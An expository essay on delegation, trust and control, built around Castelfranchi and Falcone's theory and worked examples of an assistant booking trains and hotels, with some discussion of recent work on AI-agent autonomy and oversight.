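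Even in the top left-hand cell, where the task is closed for both Anna and Ben, they may have different tasks in mind. Anna may be sure that "the usual" means the 8:10 while Ben is equally sure that it means the 9:10.

The surprise in the top right-hand cell is a problem for the definition of discretion. Ben has to decide which of two trains to book, but Anna has not delegated this decision, because she doesn't know it exists. The claim that open delegation always includes searching and choosing works well when the client knows she has left something open, but here it is true only from Ben's point of view.

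Describing the task from Anna's and Ben's points of view explains what each of them does, but who should have known better depends on what Ben could have found out. If the office records show Anna on the 8:10 for nine of her last ten trips, "the usual" was specific enough, and Ben should have checked. If they show five trips on each train, her request did not specify which one she wanted. This third standard depends on the information available to both of them, not just on their beliefs.

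Ben could also ask her which train she means, but Tomašev and colleagues give some reasons why contractors don't ask. Drawing on research in aviation and medicine, they note that experienced people sometimes wrongly assume a junior colleague knows what they know, and so make requests with too little detail. The junior colleague may be reluctant to question someone much more senior. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar trouble with AI agents, which may hesitate to challenge a request because their training inclines them to please people and follow instructions.

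The problem can get worse when a contractor passes the task on. Tomašev and colleagues worry about long chains in which each agent forwards a request without thinking, spreading a small mismatch with the client's intention. They want agents to recognise when a harmless-looking request is ambiguous enough to take back to whoever made it, or to a human. If Ben forwards "Book the usual for Anna" to Carla, who has never booked for Anna, Carla knows even less than he does about what it means. She may well look up the last ticket, see the 9:10 and book it without noticing there was anything to decide.

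## Trust, checking and changing a delegation under way

Anna and Ben could have avoided their misunderstanding about "the usual" if she had named the 8:10 or looked at the booking before he paid. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, how much a client spells out and how closely she checks depend on how much she trusts the contractor. In the symposium paper, they write that trust "determines the level and kind of delegation".

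### The beliefs that make up trust

For Castelfranchi and Falcone, trust is always trust in a particular agent for a particular goal. Anna may trust Ben with her train ticket but not with her tax return. Her trust consists mainly of four beliefs:

- Competence: Ben is able to buy the ticket.
- Disposition: Ben will actually buy it, which takes both willingness and persistence.
- Dependence: Anna needs Ben to buy it, or is at least better off relying on him.
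- Fulfilment: Anna will end up with a ticket, thanks to Ben.

The dependence belief is about whether Anna needs Ben, not how highly she thinks of him. She may think just as highly of a travel agent in Palermo, but she doesn't need one while Ben is down the corridor.

A client can also expect a result without trusting anyone in particular to produce it. Anna may be sure she will have a ticket by Monday because the office always provides one, even if she doesn't know whether Ben or an outside agency buys it. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this trusting "that" something will happen and distinguish it from trust in a person.

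Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that trust is more than a subjective probability. They concede that if it were only that, the economist Oliver Williamson would be right that the word "trust" adds nothing to the study of commerce, because traders simply estimate the chance of a loss and act on it. Their counterexample is an anxious father whose daughter is going out with a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the boy's education, character and morals, not for the probability that the boy will assault her, and he doesn't care what colour the boy's car is. A theory that starts from a probability can't explain why some of these facts matter and others don't.

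Williamson could answer that the father is just collecting evidence for a probability. A better reason to keep the beliefs separate is that doubts about them need different remedies. If Anna doubts Ben's competence, she can show him how the website works. If she doubts his willingness, she can tell him why the trip matters. Neither would help if she is worried that the trains will be full.

People may not give all these beliefs the same weight. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Cantucci and colleagues found, in a study of 373 people, that a robot's competence was the main influence on their readiness to trust it with a task. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that competence matters most in general. People seldom doubt a robot's willingness to do a task, so willingness may have mattered less than it would with a human colleague.

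### The degree of trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula for trust, which multiplies the client's confidence in the contractor's ability, in its performance and in the circumstances, reads in full:

DoT(A, B, τ) = DoC(A, Opp(B, α, g)) × DoC(A, Ability(B, α)) × DoC(A, WillDo(B, α, g))

DoT is the degree of trust, which lies between 0 and 1. DoC is the "degree of credibility" that a belief has for the client, and Opp stands for the opportunity that circumstances give the contractor. For a contractor with a mind, WillDo has two factors of its own:

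DoC(A, WillDo(B, α, g)) = DoC(A, Intend(B, α, g)) × DoC(A, Persist(B, α, g))

Suppose Anna puts the chance that Ben can use the booking site at 0.95, the chance that he intends to book at 0.9, and the chance that he will persist if something interrupts him at 0.9. She puts the chance that seats will be left at 0.8. Then

- WillDo = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- DoT = 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.81 ≈ 0.62

The factors that concern Ben himself multiply to about 0.77. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this part internal trust, and they call the part that depends on circumstances external trust. To improve her chance of a ticket, Anna should start with the circumstances. Booking a week earlier might raise the chance of finding seats to 0.95 and the total to 0.73, while the total would rise only to 0.65 if Ben knew how to use the website perfectly.

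Castelfranchi and Falcone claim that two clients, or the same client on two occasions, may decide differently at the same overall probability, depending on how much of it comes from internal trust and how much from the circumstances. Anna might give Ben an internal score of 0.95 and the circumstances 0.65, or the other way round, and get 0.62 both times. In the first case she may ask him because she thinks he'll do everything he can. In the second she may decide not to, because she feels that the job is easy but Ben isn't the person for it. The formula alone can't produce this difference, because the result is the same in both cases, so Anna would need to set a separate minimum for internal trust.

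The multiplication also assumes that the beliefs are independent, as Castelfranchi and Falcone state. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that Ben can't work the site and a 10% chance that he won't try. If these are independent, the chance that he can work the site and will try is 81%. But people often put off jobs they can't do. If Ben would fail to try exactly when he can't work the site, the chance is 90%, and if the two problems never occurred together, it would be 80%. The error is modest here, but it grows with the number of factors.

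Castelfranchi and Falcone describe a case in which independence fails. They write that a client who trusts the contractor's abilities also trusts it to create opportunities and react to outside problems. For example, if Ben is good at finding tickets, he may know that the railway releases unsold group seats on Thursday evenings. His skill then raises the chance that he will find a seat, so Anna can't estimate his skill and that chance separately.

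Castelfranchi and Falcone want degrees of credibility to express both how likely the client thinks something is and how much the client trusts that belief, so these degrees are also not quite probabilities. Anna might estimate Ben's competence at 0.9 after watching him make a hundred bookings, or after a colleague's passing remark. She would revise the second estimate much more readily, but a single number can't represent that difference.

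### When trust is enough

Since trust has degrees and the decision to delegate has none, Castelfranchi and Falcone put a threshold between them.

Castelfranchi and Falcone treat trust as continuous partly in reply to the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who spoke of trust only where the client stands to lose more than she could gain. They agree with him that greater risks require greater trust, but they see no reason for a cut-off, since Anna needs some trust in Ben even to let him fetch her a coffee.

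Their rule for delegating is that the risk the client accepts in case of failure should be smaller than the expected benefit of success. One natural reading weights each outcome by its probability. Suppose Anna values having the ticket, without the trouble of buying it, at 50 points and rates the harm of having no ticket at 60. If her degree of trust in Ben is 0.62, the expected benefit is 0.62 × 50 = 31 and the expected harm is 0.38 × 60 ≈ 23, so she should leave it to him. With these values, she should delegate whenever her trust exceeds 60/110, or about 0.55. If the meeting were important enough to raise the harm to 100 points, the threshold would be about 0.67, and her trust in Ben would be too low.

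This comparison leaves out Anna's other options, such as asking Carla or going to the station herself. Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that the full equation has to include them. Ben may pass the test and still be a worse choice than Carla.

The threshold also varies from person to person, because some people accept more risk than others. Tomašev and colleagues blur this point by defining trust as the client's degree of belief that a contractor can carry out a task as intended, but also describing it as a private threshold that the client sets. Two people may agree that Ben is 62 per cent likely to get the ticket, yet only the bolder one may ask him. It is clearer to say that they trust Ben equally but differ in how much trust they require.

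Castelfranchi and Falcone add an "acceptable damage" threshold, beyond which the client may refuse to risk a harm, however unlikely it is and however much she stands to gain. For example, Anna might refuse to hand her only passport to a courier the day before a flight, even if that courier has never lost a parcel.

Taken literally, though, this rule would stop her from taking the train to Milan, because a serious mistake by the driver could kill her, and presumably she finds that damage unacceptable. She boards anyway because a fatal mistake is so unlikely, so the acceptable-damage threshold needs an exception for tiny probabilities. The threshold is more accurate as a description of how people make some decisions than as a rule for how they should make all of them.

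### Trusting one part of a task more than another

Anna can decide separately about each part of a trip, so degrees of trust can lead to degrees of delegation, even though her choice about the whole trip may be a simple yes or no. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that in open delegation the client must trust the contractor to find or build a plan, choose among alternatives, stick to the chosen plan, provide the resources and check its own performance. They say that a client who keeps the planning, choosing or checking for herself does so because she trusts only some of the contractor's abilities.

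Suppose Anna trusts Ben to find trains but not to judge hotels, because he never notices noise. She leaves a task to him only if her trust in him for that task is at least 0.8.

| Part of the trip | Anna's trust in Ben | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding trains that arrive in time | 0.95 | Leaves it to him |
| Choosing one of them | 0.9 | Leaves it to him |
| Finding hotels with free rooms | 0.9 | Asks him for a list |
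| Judging which hotel is quiet | 0.4 | Chooses from the list herself |
| Paying for the train and the room | 0.95 | Leaves it to him |
| Noticing a wrong date | 0.6 | Reads the confirmations herself |

Anna ends up using open delegation for the train and nearly closed delegation for the hotel payment, and she checks the dates herself. Asking how much she trusts Ben with "the trip" would not have shown these differences. If she had also left the hotel to his judgement, the first five numbers would multiply to about 0.29, and she probably would not have asked him for anything.

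Deciding part by part can also mislead her. The four parts she leaves to Ben each pass her threshold of 0.8, but together they come to only 0.73. A client who divided a job finely enough could convince herself to delegate almost anything. She has to consider the whole job as well, or set a higher threshold for the parts whose failure would ruin the rest.

Falcone and Castelfranchi's explanation of why clients don't delegate everything is also too narrow. Anna may choose the hotel herself because she enjoys looking at pictures of hotels, or because the office requires travellers to choose their own. Castelfranchi and Falcone's broader list of beliefs can explain the first reason, since Anna would not believe that she is better off relying on Ben, but not the second, since the office rule has nothing to do with her beliefs about him.

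People can also extend their trust in one ability to areas where it has no basis. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* warns that people may give a robot authority because it seems competent, regardless of what they have agreed to. If Ben is excellent with timetables, Anna may give him her email password so that he can collect the confirmations, although that skill is no evidence that he will be discreet with her private emails.

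Castelfranchi and Falcone describe what happens when a client misjudges the contractor. A client with too much confidence may choose an incompetent contractor, fail to check on it, or delegate too openly, leaving it to make plans and choices beyond its ability. A client with too little confidence passes over good contractors, demands too much proof, and checks so often that she gets in the way. She also specifies too much, which wastes the contractor's intelligence and local knowledge.

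Castelfranchi and Falcone don't regard a very good opinion of the contractor as over-confidence if the evidence supports it. But gathering evidence can take too much effort, and they say it should stop when another piece of evidence wouldn't improve the decision enough to justify the effort of getting it. If Anna interviewed three of Ben's former managers before letting him buy a thirty-euro ticket, she would learn more than she needed to know.

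### Who checks the work

In the symposium paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi use "control" only for checking whether a task has succeeded, for example by opening Anna's confirmation and reading the date. They assume for simplicity that one agent does the checking, and they list at least four places where the client can put it:

- The contractor checks. Ben reads the confirmation himself and tells Anna that all is well.
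- A third agent checks. Ben forwards the confirmation to Carla.
- Nobody checks. Anna finds out on the platform whether her ticket is valid.
- The client checks. Ben forwards the confirmation to Anna.

The client may say which arrangement she wants, but often she doesn't have to. If Carla's job is to approve travel costs, everyone knows she will see the booking. If Anna has read every confirmation for the last two years, Ben will expect her to read this one too.

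When Anna hands over the checking, she delegates a second task, with its own action (reading the confirmation) and its own result (someone knows whether the ticket is right). So she also has to trust the checker. She could ask someone to check on Carla, and someone else to check on that person, but eventually she has to rely on somebody or check the ticket herself.

Ben can check his own bookings with little effort, and he knows best what he did, but a person who has misread a date once is likely to misread it again. Suppose he gets the date wrong in one booking out of twenty. If he catches half of these mistakes, one booking in forty is still wrong. If Carla, who hasn't seen the bookings before, checks them instead and catches nine out of ten mistakes, only one booking in two hundred is wrong.

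Giving up control can be sensible when finding a mistake would be more trouble than the mistake itself. Control is hard to give up completely, though, because Ben will notice if the site rejects his card even if nobody has asked him to check anything. Anna has given up only the separate check on whether the purchase worked.

Software engineers face a version of this choice when AI agents write code for them. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes assistive trust, where a person remains the main decision-maker, from delegated trust, where the agent may modify code and run tools. It also has a category for trust in code that other developers or agents later reuse. Reuse affects where to put a check. If Ben mistypes Anna's passport number in the office booking system, she may get to Milan without trouble, and Carla may use the wrong number for a flight a year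 later. Anna's check on her trip would have come too early, or in the wrong place, to protect Carla.

### Stepping in when something is wrong

Anna can find a mistake by checking Ben's work, but checking doesn't correct it. In their 2001 IEEE article, Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore describe control as feedback plus intervention. Feedback is information about how the work is going, which Anna can get by looking or by having Ben report to her. Intervention is what she does in response.

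A client may be able to monitor a task without being able to intervene in it, or the reverse. If Anna is on a plane where she can see Ben's bookings but can't send messages, she may watch him book the wrong day and be unable to stop him. When she can take calls, she can also share the work by asking Carla to monitor the bookings and ring her if one looks odd, so that Anna only has to intervene.

Their theory includes five kinds of intervention:

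- Stopping the task. The organisers cancel the meeting, and Anna tells Ben not to book.
- Substitution. Ben can't get past the payment page, so Anna pays with her own card.
- Correcting the delegation. All the trains are full, so Anna asks for a hire car instead.
- Specifying the delegation further, or making it more abstract. Anna sees Ben hesitate between two trains and tells him to take the 8:10, or she drops her demand for a window seat and says that any seat will do.
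- Repairing the delegation. Ben has locked the office account by mistyping the password. Anna leaves his task as it is but rings the railway to have the account unlocked.

Stopping and substitution take work away from the contractor, while a repair adds an action that nobody had planned. Making the task more abstract leaves more decisions to the contractor. Intervention is therefore not always a rebuke, although a contractor may take it as one. Anna can intervene in most of these ways either by speaking to Ben or by acting on the task directly. If she acts directly, she has to tell him, or he may keep working on something she has already done.

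Some of the five kinds can happen more often than others. Anna can normally stop a booking only once, but she might correct or specify it many times. How often she can usefully do so depends on how often she gets feedback. Feedback may come at fixed times, as when Ben reports every evening at six, or at set stages of the work, as when he reports after choosing a train and again before paying. A report before payment is more useful for a ticket that he can't return, because if he chooses and pays between two evening reports, Anna hears about a bad choice too late to change it.

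A client and contractor can also agree in advance on limits to the client's interventions. Anna may promise not to interfere at all, to change the train at most once, or to comment only between stages, or she may keep the right to step in at any moment. Ben can plan much further ahead if she promises not to interfere than if she keeps that right.

Management researchers often use "control" more broadly. Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023) define it as directing and regulating behaviour through rules, norms, procedures, incentives and enforcement. By this definition, the office controls Ben if it offers him a bonus for finding cheap fares, even if nobody looks at his bookings until the end of the year. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's sense, the bonus itself is not control, because offering it involves neither monitoring how a booking is going nor correcting a bad one.

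### Whether checking replaces trust or builds it

In *Trust and control* (2000), Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish strict trust, which is trust in the contractor's own willingness and competence, from "global" trust that the whole arrangement will work. They accept the common view that there is no trust where there is control, but only for strict trust. Relying on somebody takes global trust. Control can make up for a lack of strict trust and so bring global trust up to the level the client needs.

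Suppose Anna thinks Ben has an 80 per cent chance of booking a ticket correctly, and she won't delegate unless the chance is at least 90 per cent. If Carla checks the booking and would catch three out of four mistakes in time to correct them, the chance of a correct ticket rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95. Anna can now leave the booking to Ben, although her opinion of him hasn't changed.

Castelfranchi and Falcone object to saying that surveillance replaces trust, because they think control shifts the client's reliance from one thing to another. Anna now has to trust Carla, the check itself, and Ben's willingness to let Carla see what he does. If Ben can book through an account that Carla can't open, the figure of 0.95 is unfounded.

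*Trust and control* also claims that checking can increase strict trust by making the contractor more willing or more effective. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish control that aims to prevent mistakes, by influencing the contractor, from control that aims to limit the damage after a mistake. If Ben knows that Carla will read his bookings, he may look at the date twice before he pays, so her check can improve the booking before she sees it. This "pushing or influencing" control is close to the incentives in Lumineau and colleagues' definition.

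But some people work worse when watched. Suppose Ben books correctly 90 per cent of the time unwatched, but only 80 per cent of the time when Carla watches him, because he gets nervous. If Carla catches a proportion c of his mistakes in time, the chance of a correct ticket with her watching is 0.8 + 0.2c. This exceeds 0.9 only if she catches more than half of them. If c is 0.75, the chance is 0.95, so Anna should have him watched, even though being watched makes him a less reliable contractor. If c is 0.4, the chance is 0.88, so she should leave him unwatched.

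This case is consistent with Castelfranchi and Falcone's position, since they say that control can make a contractor more or less reliable, depending on the circumstances. Control therefore may or may not build trust. To know whether it will, Anna needs to know how Ben reacts to being observed and how many mistakes the observer would catch.

Anna might try to avoid the problem by having Carla read the confirmations without telling Ben. If his success rate stays at 0.9 and Carla catches three mistakes out of four, the chance of a correct ticket is 0.975, higher than in any of the other arrangements. But Ben might find out, and Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000) describe how distrust can provoke distrust in return. He might stop telling Anna about problems if he thought she was collecting evidence against him. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that a client's caution can also make the contractor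 trust her more. Ben may be glad to work for someone who checks dates, since he won't be the only one to blame if one is wrong.

The effects can also change over time. Ben may be careful in the first month because Carla reads everything, but by the sixth he may have stopped looking at dates for the same reason. Anna would then be wrong to conclude from six months of correct tickets that he no longer needs a checker.

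Two recent papers on AI agents seem to disagree about how trust relates to oversight, but they can both be right. Tomašev and colleagues write that higher trust lets a client do less monitoring and verification. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* holds that settings of delegated trust require stronger oversight. For a given task, a client has less reason to check a contractor she trusts more. But an agent that can change the code itself can do more damage than one that only suggests changes, so she has more reason to check it even if she trusts both equally.

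### Changing the delegation during the work

Trust changes as the work goes on, and the delegation can change too. The organisers of the 1999 Stanford symposium used the term "adjustable autonomy" for changing an agent's level of autonomy to suit the situation. Falcone and Castelfranchi offered their framework there as background for a theory of adjustable autonomy and left the study of changes over time to later work, which appeared in 2001.

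Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *Tuning the Collaboration Level with Autonomous Agents*, describe adjustment as bilateral, bidirectional and multidimensional. It is bilateral because either the client or the contractor can change the delegation, bidirectional because either can widen or narrow what the contractor may do, and multidimensional because they can change one aspect without changing the others. On Wednesday, for example, Anna might let Ben choose the hotel after all but start reading his confirmations more carefully, so that he has more discretion but is monitored more closely.

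The task can change without changing the contractor's freedom. If Anna asks for the 9:10 instead of the 8:10, Ben has a different job but just as much to decide. In both 2001 articles, Falcone and Castelfranchi ask when a new delegation brings a corresponding change in autonomy.

Castelfranchi and Falcone trace the client's adjustments to a "crisis of trust". Suppose Ben sends Anna a list of trains and two of them don't run on Tuesdays. She lowers her estimate of his ability to find trains from 0.95 to 0.6, which is below her threshold of 0.8, so she picks the train herself and leaves him only the payment. "Crisis" is an odd word for cases where the client's trust increases. For example, if his list includes a quiet hotel she didn't know about, she may decide she had underrated his judgement and let him choose next time.

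Anna can also take a task back without thinking any worse of Ben. In the earlier calculation, she trusted him to degree 0.62, above the threshold of 0.55. If she learns on Monday that the meeting will decide a large contract, a failure would do more harm, so the threshold rises to 0.67 and she buys the ticket herself. A lack of time can have the same effect, since a mistake on Monday night leaves no time to put it right, instead of the three days left on Friday. Falcone and Castelfranchi's account of the client's reasons therefore seems incomplete, unless "crisis of trust" covers any case in which the client no longer trusts the contractor enough for the purpose.

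The contractor's reasons for changing the delegation start from disagreement with the client's trust. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, the contractor may have more or less confidence than the client in itself or in outside circumstances.

Suppose Anna has asked Ben only to book the 8:10 train. If he knows the line well and has heard that the 8:10 is often late, he may think she has trusted him too little and ask to choose the train himself. If she has instead left the whole journey to him and it turns out to involve a night ferry, he may think she has trusted him too much and ask her to decide. In both cases, they disagree about how far she should trust him. In *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022) apply the same idea to a robot that learns how far to trust its own ability to understand its user.

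Doubts about circumstances can justify either narrowing or widening the contractor's role, depending on whether the client or the contractor is better placed to deal with the problem. If Ben hears rumours of a strike that Anna hasn't heard, he will be less confident than she is that the trains will run. He might narrow his role by asking her what to do, or he might ask for more freedom, so that he can switch to a coach at short notice if he can't reach her.

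Ben can narrow his role by asking Anna to decide, as long as he asks in time. Widening it without asking is riskier, even to help her. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* raises this problem for robots, since it is unclear whether a user has consented when a robot infers what the user wants and acts without a request. The risk is lower if Anna has told Ben beforehand that he may change the train when he has to.

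Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore also consider the contractor's freedom to reopen the negotiation, which they call meta-autonomy. If Anna has said, "Ring me if anything changes," Ben can propose a different train and wait for her answer. If she has fixed the train and said, "Don't ring me, I'll be in meetings all day," he can only carry on with a booking he thinks is a mistake, change it without permission, or give up the task.

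When Anna and Ben have an agreement, they also have to change it together, because even a reasonable change made by one alone leaves the other working from the old agreement. If Anna loses patience on Monday afternoon and buys a ticket herself without telling Ben, he still believes she is counting on him and may buy a second one. If Ben decides he can't book the ferry and stops trying without telling Anna, she still believes he is booking it.

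## How the degree of delegation sets the assistant's discretion

Ben gains no freedom if Anna merely asks for a different train, but he does if she lets him pick one. Near the end of the symposium paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi set out what they think makes the difference. Their thesis is that a contractor B is more autonomous of a client A regarding a task:

- the more open the delegation is, meaning the less A specifies the task, or
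- the more control actions A gives up or delegates to B, or
- the more decisions about the task A delegates to B, which is what they call B's discretion.

The thesis compares delegations without assigning anyone an amount of autonomy. It concerns autonomy from a particular agent in a particular task. Anna may let Ben choose her hotel, for example, while the office's travel rules still bind him and he has no say in her tax return. Castelfranchi (1995) had already argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* that autonomy is a relational concept.

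### Executive, planning and goal autonomy

The thesis concerns what Ben may decide, not what resources he has. "Autonomy" can also mean self-sufficiency, and in that sense Ben is more autonomous from Anna if he can pay without her card.

Within this second sense, Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish executive, planning and goal autonomy. A contractor with only executive autonomy may decide only how to execute a plan that the client has completely specified. Ben has this kind of autonomy if Anna specifies the train, the carriage and the seat. With planning autonomy, he may choose his own plan for reaching her goal, such as any route that gets her to Milan by noon. With goal autonomy, he may have or find goals himself. For example, he could decide that somebody from the office ought to be in Milan on Tuesday.

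The terms vary between texts. Castelfranchi's 1995 paper distinguishes only executive from motivational autonomy. In the abstract of their 2001 article, Falcone and Castelfranchi connect "execution autonomy" with the openness of the delegation, so a contractor who chooses the whole plan has a lot of it, whereas in the symposium paper a contractor with only executive autonomy doesn't choose a plan.

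Falcone and Castelfranchi set goal autonomy aside. They must mean only goals that don't come from the client's, because planning itself gives the contractor new goals. Once Ben settles on the 6:10, for example, he has the goal of finding a seat on it. But he has that goal only because Anna needs to be in Milan, and he would drop it if she cancelled.

Suppose Anna leaves the choice of hotel to Ben, and he books one because he collects loyalty points from the chain. He has stayed within her request. The thesis describes how much he may decide, but not whose interests he has in mind. Anna needs to know both before she can say whether giving him more discretion is a good idea.

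### The argument behind the thesis

Falcone and Castelfranchi offer the thesis as something that follows from their analysis of delegation, without spelling out the steps. The argument seems to need four premises:

1. A contractor is autonomous of a client regarding a task to the extent that the contractor, rather than the client, settles how the task goes.
2. The contractor settles whatever the client leaves unspecified.
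3. A client who gives up checking, or leaves it to the contractor, settles less herself.
4. Each decision the client delegates is one more thing that the contractor settles.

Premise 1 works as a definition of autonomy, but it is not the only one in use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), a framework for developers, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. By that definition, a program that runs calculations in the background unsupervised all day is highly autonomous, even if its instructions leave it nothing to decide. Deciding things and working unattended are therefore separate ideas. Openness and delegated decisions concern deciding, while control has at least as much to do with working unattended. Including all three in one thesis is reasonable, but it causes trouble when they don't vary together.

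### Counting Anna's options

Premise 2 is easiest to test with numbers. Anna must be in Milan by noon on Tuesday and needs a room for that night. Four trains arrive in time and three hotels have rooms. The table gives the total cost of each combination in euros.

| | Guest house (80) | Station hotel (100) | Park hotel (130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6:10 train (30)** | 110 | 130 | 160 |
| **7:10 train (45)** | 125 | 145 | 175 |
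| **8:10 train (60)** | 140 | 160 | 190 |
| **9:10 train (55)** | 135 | 155 | 185 |

If Anna specifies only the result, Ben can choose among 4 × 3 = 12 combinations of departure and hotel. If she insists on the 8:10, 3 remain. If she also names the station hotel, only 1 remains. This fits the thesis that the more detail the delegator specifies, the less discretion the assistant has.

Now suppose she names neither the train nor the hotel but tells him to spend no more than €120 in all. Only the 6:10 with the guest house meets this limit, so Ben again has one combination left. But her request is still open, because he has to look up the fares and room rates, add them up and find the combination that is cheap enough. When she named the train and the hotel, he only had to pay for them.

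Adding a budget to Anna's request makes it less open and reduces Ben's options from 12 to 1, so one could defend the premise by treating the budget as just another detail. But naming the train and the hotel also leaves Ben with 1 option, and only that request is closed. Anna therefore can't work out how open her request is from the number of options Ben has, or the reverse.

Even if Anna does nothing to change the delegation, a fare change can alter how many combinations Ben can choose from. If the fare for the 7:10 drops from €45 to €35 overnight, that train and the guest house together cost €115, and Ben has two combinations to choose from. If the 6:10 goes up to €45 instead, he has none and must go back to Anna.

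Whether Ben has discretion under the €120 limit depends on how one reads the definition. Anna has delegated a decision in the sense that she left the choice of train and hotel to him and may well believe there is a real choice to make. But only one combination is acceptable, so his work is more like calculating than deciding. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for this when they say that open delegation always includes searching for a plan but only sometimes includes deciding between alternatives.

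Premise 2 therefore needs a qualification. The contractor decides what the client leaves unspecified only if the task can still be done in more than one way and nobody else has already decided. In the budget case, circumstances settle the matter, and an office rule or a railway timetable can also settle it.

The counts also depend on what one treats as a separate option. If the 8:10 train has 300 free seats and each is a separate option, Ben has 300 ways to carry out a request that names the train and the hotel, compared with 12 in the table. That doesn't mean he is freer when Anna names both. Comparisons work better when one set of options includes the other, as with the sets of strategies that satisfy an order.

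### Checking and deciding

Premise 3 concerns control. In the thesis, Falcone and Castelfranchi count only control that the client gives up or delegates to the contractor. They say elsewhere that a client may also hand the checking to a third agent, but the thesis doesn't include this case. The omission makes sense, because the contractor might then be more autonomous of the client without being any freer. If Anna has Carla read the confirmations, Ben no longer answers to Anna for each booking, but he does answer to Carla.

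If Anna keeps the checking for herself, she does not obviously reduce Ben's discretion. In the symposium paper, control only means finding out whether an action has succeeded. If she opens the confirmation after he has paid to see whether the train arrives before noon, any of the 12 combinations would have passed, so Ben had as much to decide as if she had never looked.

Anna's checking can still influence Ben. If he expects her to dislike a 6:10 departure, he may book the 8:10, although she has allowed both. Checking before payment differs from checking afterwards, because if Anna must approve the booking before Ben pays, he only proposes a combination and she decides. So premise 3 is weak if control means only looking at the result, and much stronger if it includes the power to intervene, as it does in the 2001 article.

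Leaving the check to Ben also means he decides whether the booking is right. In that case the second line of the thesis overlaps with the third.

Premise 4 is close to being true by definition, but "more decisions" requires a way to count them, and Falcone and Castelfranchi define discretion only as the delegation of *some* decision. Anna's trip could count as one decision with 12 possible answers, or as two decisions with 4 and 3 possible answers. One way to get the same total for both is to add the logarithms of the number of possible answers, as information theory does. The single decision then counts as log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits, and the two decisions count as log₂ 4 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2 + 1.58 = 3.58 bits. The €120 limit leaves Ben one option, so he has log₂ 1 = 0 bits to decide.

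This measure doesn't reflect how much a decision matters. Picking one of 300 seats comes to more than 8 bits, but Anna would probably care more about a choice between two hotels if one of them were an hour from her meeting.

People usually delegate decisions about a task by leaving it open, so openness and delegated decisions also rise and fall together in most delegations. The budget case is an exception, because Ben has to plan but has no choice to make.

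With these repairs, the argument supports a modest version of the thesis. If nothing else changes, a client grants the contractor more autonomy by specifying less, intervening less or delegating more decisions. The contractor may still restrict or expand what it received, as Falcone notes in *Levels of delegation and levels of adoption* (2000).

### What the client specifies, permits and makes possible

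Anna's request is only one of the limits on what Ben can do. Suppose she asks for the result alone, the office forbids employees to stay at the park hotel, and the 8:10 is sold out. Her request leaves all 12 combinations open. The office permits 4 × 2 = 8 of them, and Ben is able to book 3 × 3 = 9. Only 3 × 2 = 6 are both permitted and possible.

Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues make the distinction between permitted and possible actions central in *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2004). They treat the two as separate dimensions of autonomy and compare them with the dimensions that Falcone and Castelfranchi use. Someone can then adjust an agent's autonomy by changing what it may do or what it can do. If Anna tells Ben not to book first class, she withdraws a permission, and the restriction depends on Ben obeying her. If the office puts a limit on his card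 instead, it removes an ability, so the restriction doesn't depend on his obedience.

Bradshaw and colleagues also consider what an agent is obliged to do, which helps to identify the agent's discretion more exactly. Once Ben has agreed to arrange the trip, he is obliged to book one of the permitted combinations, and his discretion is the choice among them. Under the €120 limit he has no discretion, because only one combination is permitted and he is obliged to book it.

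Falcone and Castelfranchi tend to treat specification and permission as the same thing. They say that a contractor with executive autonomy is "not allowed to decide" anything but the execution because the client has completely specified the plan. This does no harm for most errands, since naming a train is a normal way of telling someone not to book another. But a client can leave something unspecified without permitting it. If Anna doesn't mention the park hotel, she hasn't excluded it, yet Ben still isn't allowed to book it. She can also specify something she has no power to permit, such as a first-class seat that the office won't pay for.

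This distinction recurs in recent work on AI agents. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes an "Allowed Autonomy Level", which reflects how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for an application. One of its examples is an agent that commits changes to a code repository, where people can reverse a mistake. An agent that generates and executes control commands for an industrial chemical process may be just as capable, but its actions may not be reversible, so there is good reason to allow it less autonomy.

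Evaluations of autonomy don't always distinguish what an agent can do from what it is allowed to decide. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations of AI agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score may show that an agent could book all 12 combinations, but not how many of them a client has left it to choose from.

Added abilities don't always add options either. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), "agency" means roughly how far an agent can reach, and a new tool increases it only if the agent can then accomplish more in the task at hand. If Ben gets access to a second website that sells the same four trains, he still has 12 combinations. If the site also sells tickets for one coach that arrives by noon, he has 15.

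### Whether the dimensions form one scale

Suppose Anna lets Ben book any train and hotel but reads every confirmation the same evening and changes what she doesn't like. For another trip, she gives Carla the exact train and hotel to book and never looks at the result. The thesis doesn't imply that either is more autonomous, since Ben has more to decide but nobody checks Carla's work.

We can score each delegation from 0 to 2 on openness, freedom from control and delegated decisions, in that order. Ben's scores are then (2, 0, 2) and Carla's are (0, 2, 0). Under the thesis, one contractor is more autonomous than another only if the first scores at least as high on all three and higher on at least one. A colleague with (2, 2, 2) would be more autonomous than both, but Ben and Carla can't be ranked against each other. This is a partial order, an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked.

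Adding up the scores to get a single scale requires deciding how much each one counts, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one set of weights. If the scores count equally, Ben has 4 points and Carla has 2. If freedom from control counts three times as much as each of the others, Ben still has 4 but Carla has 6.

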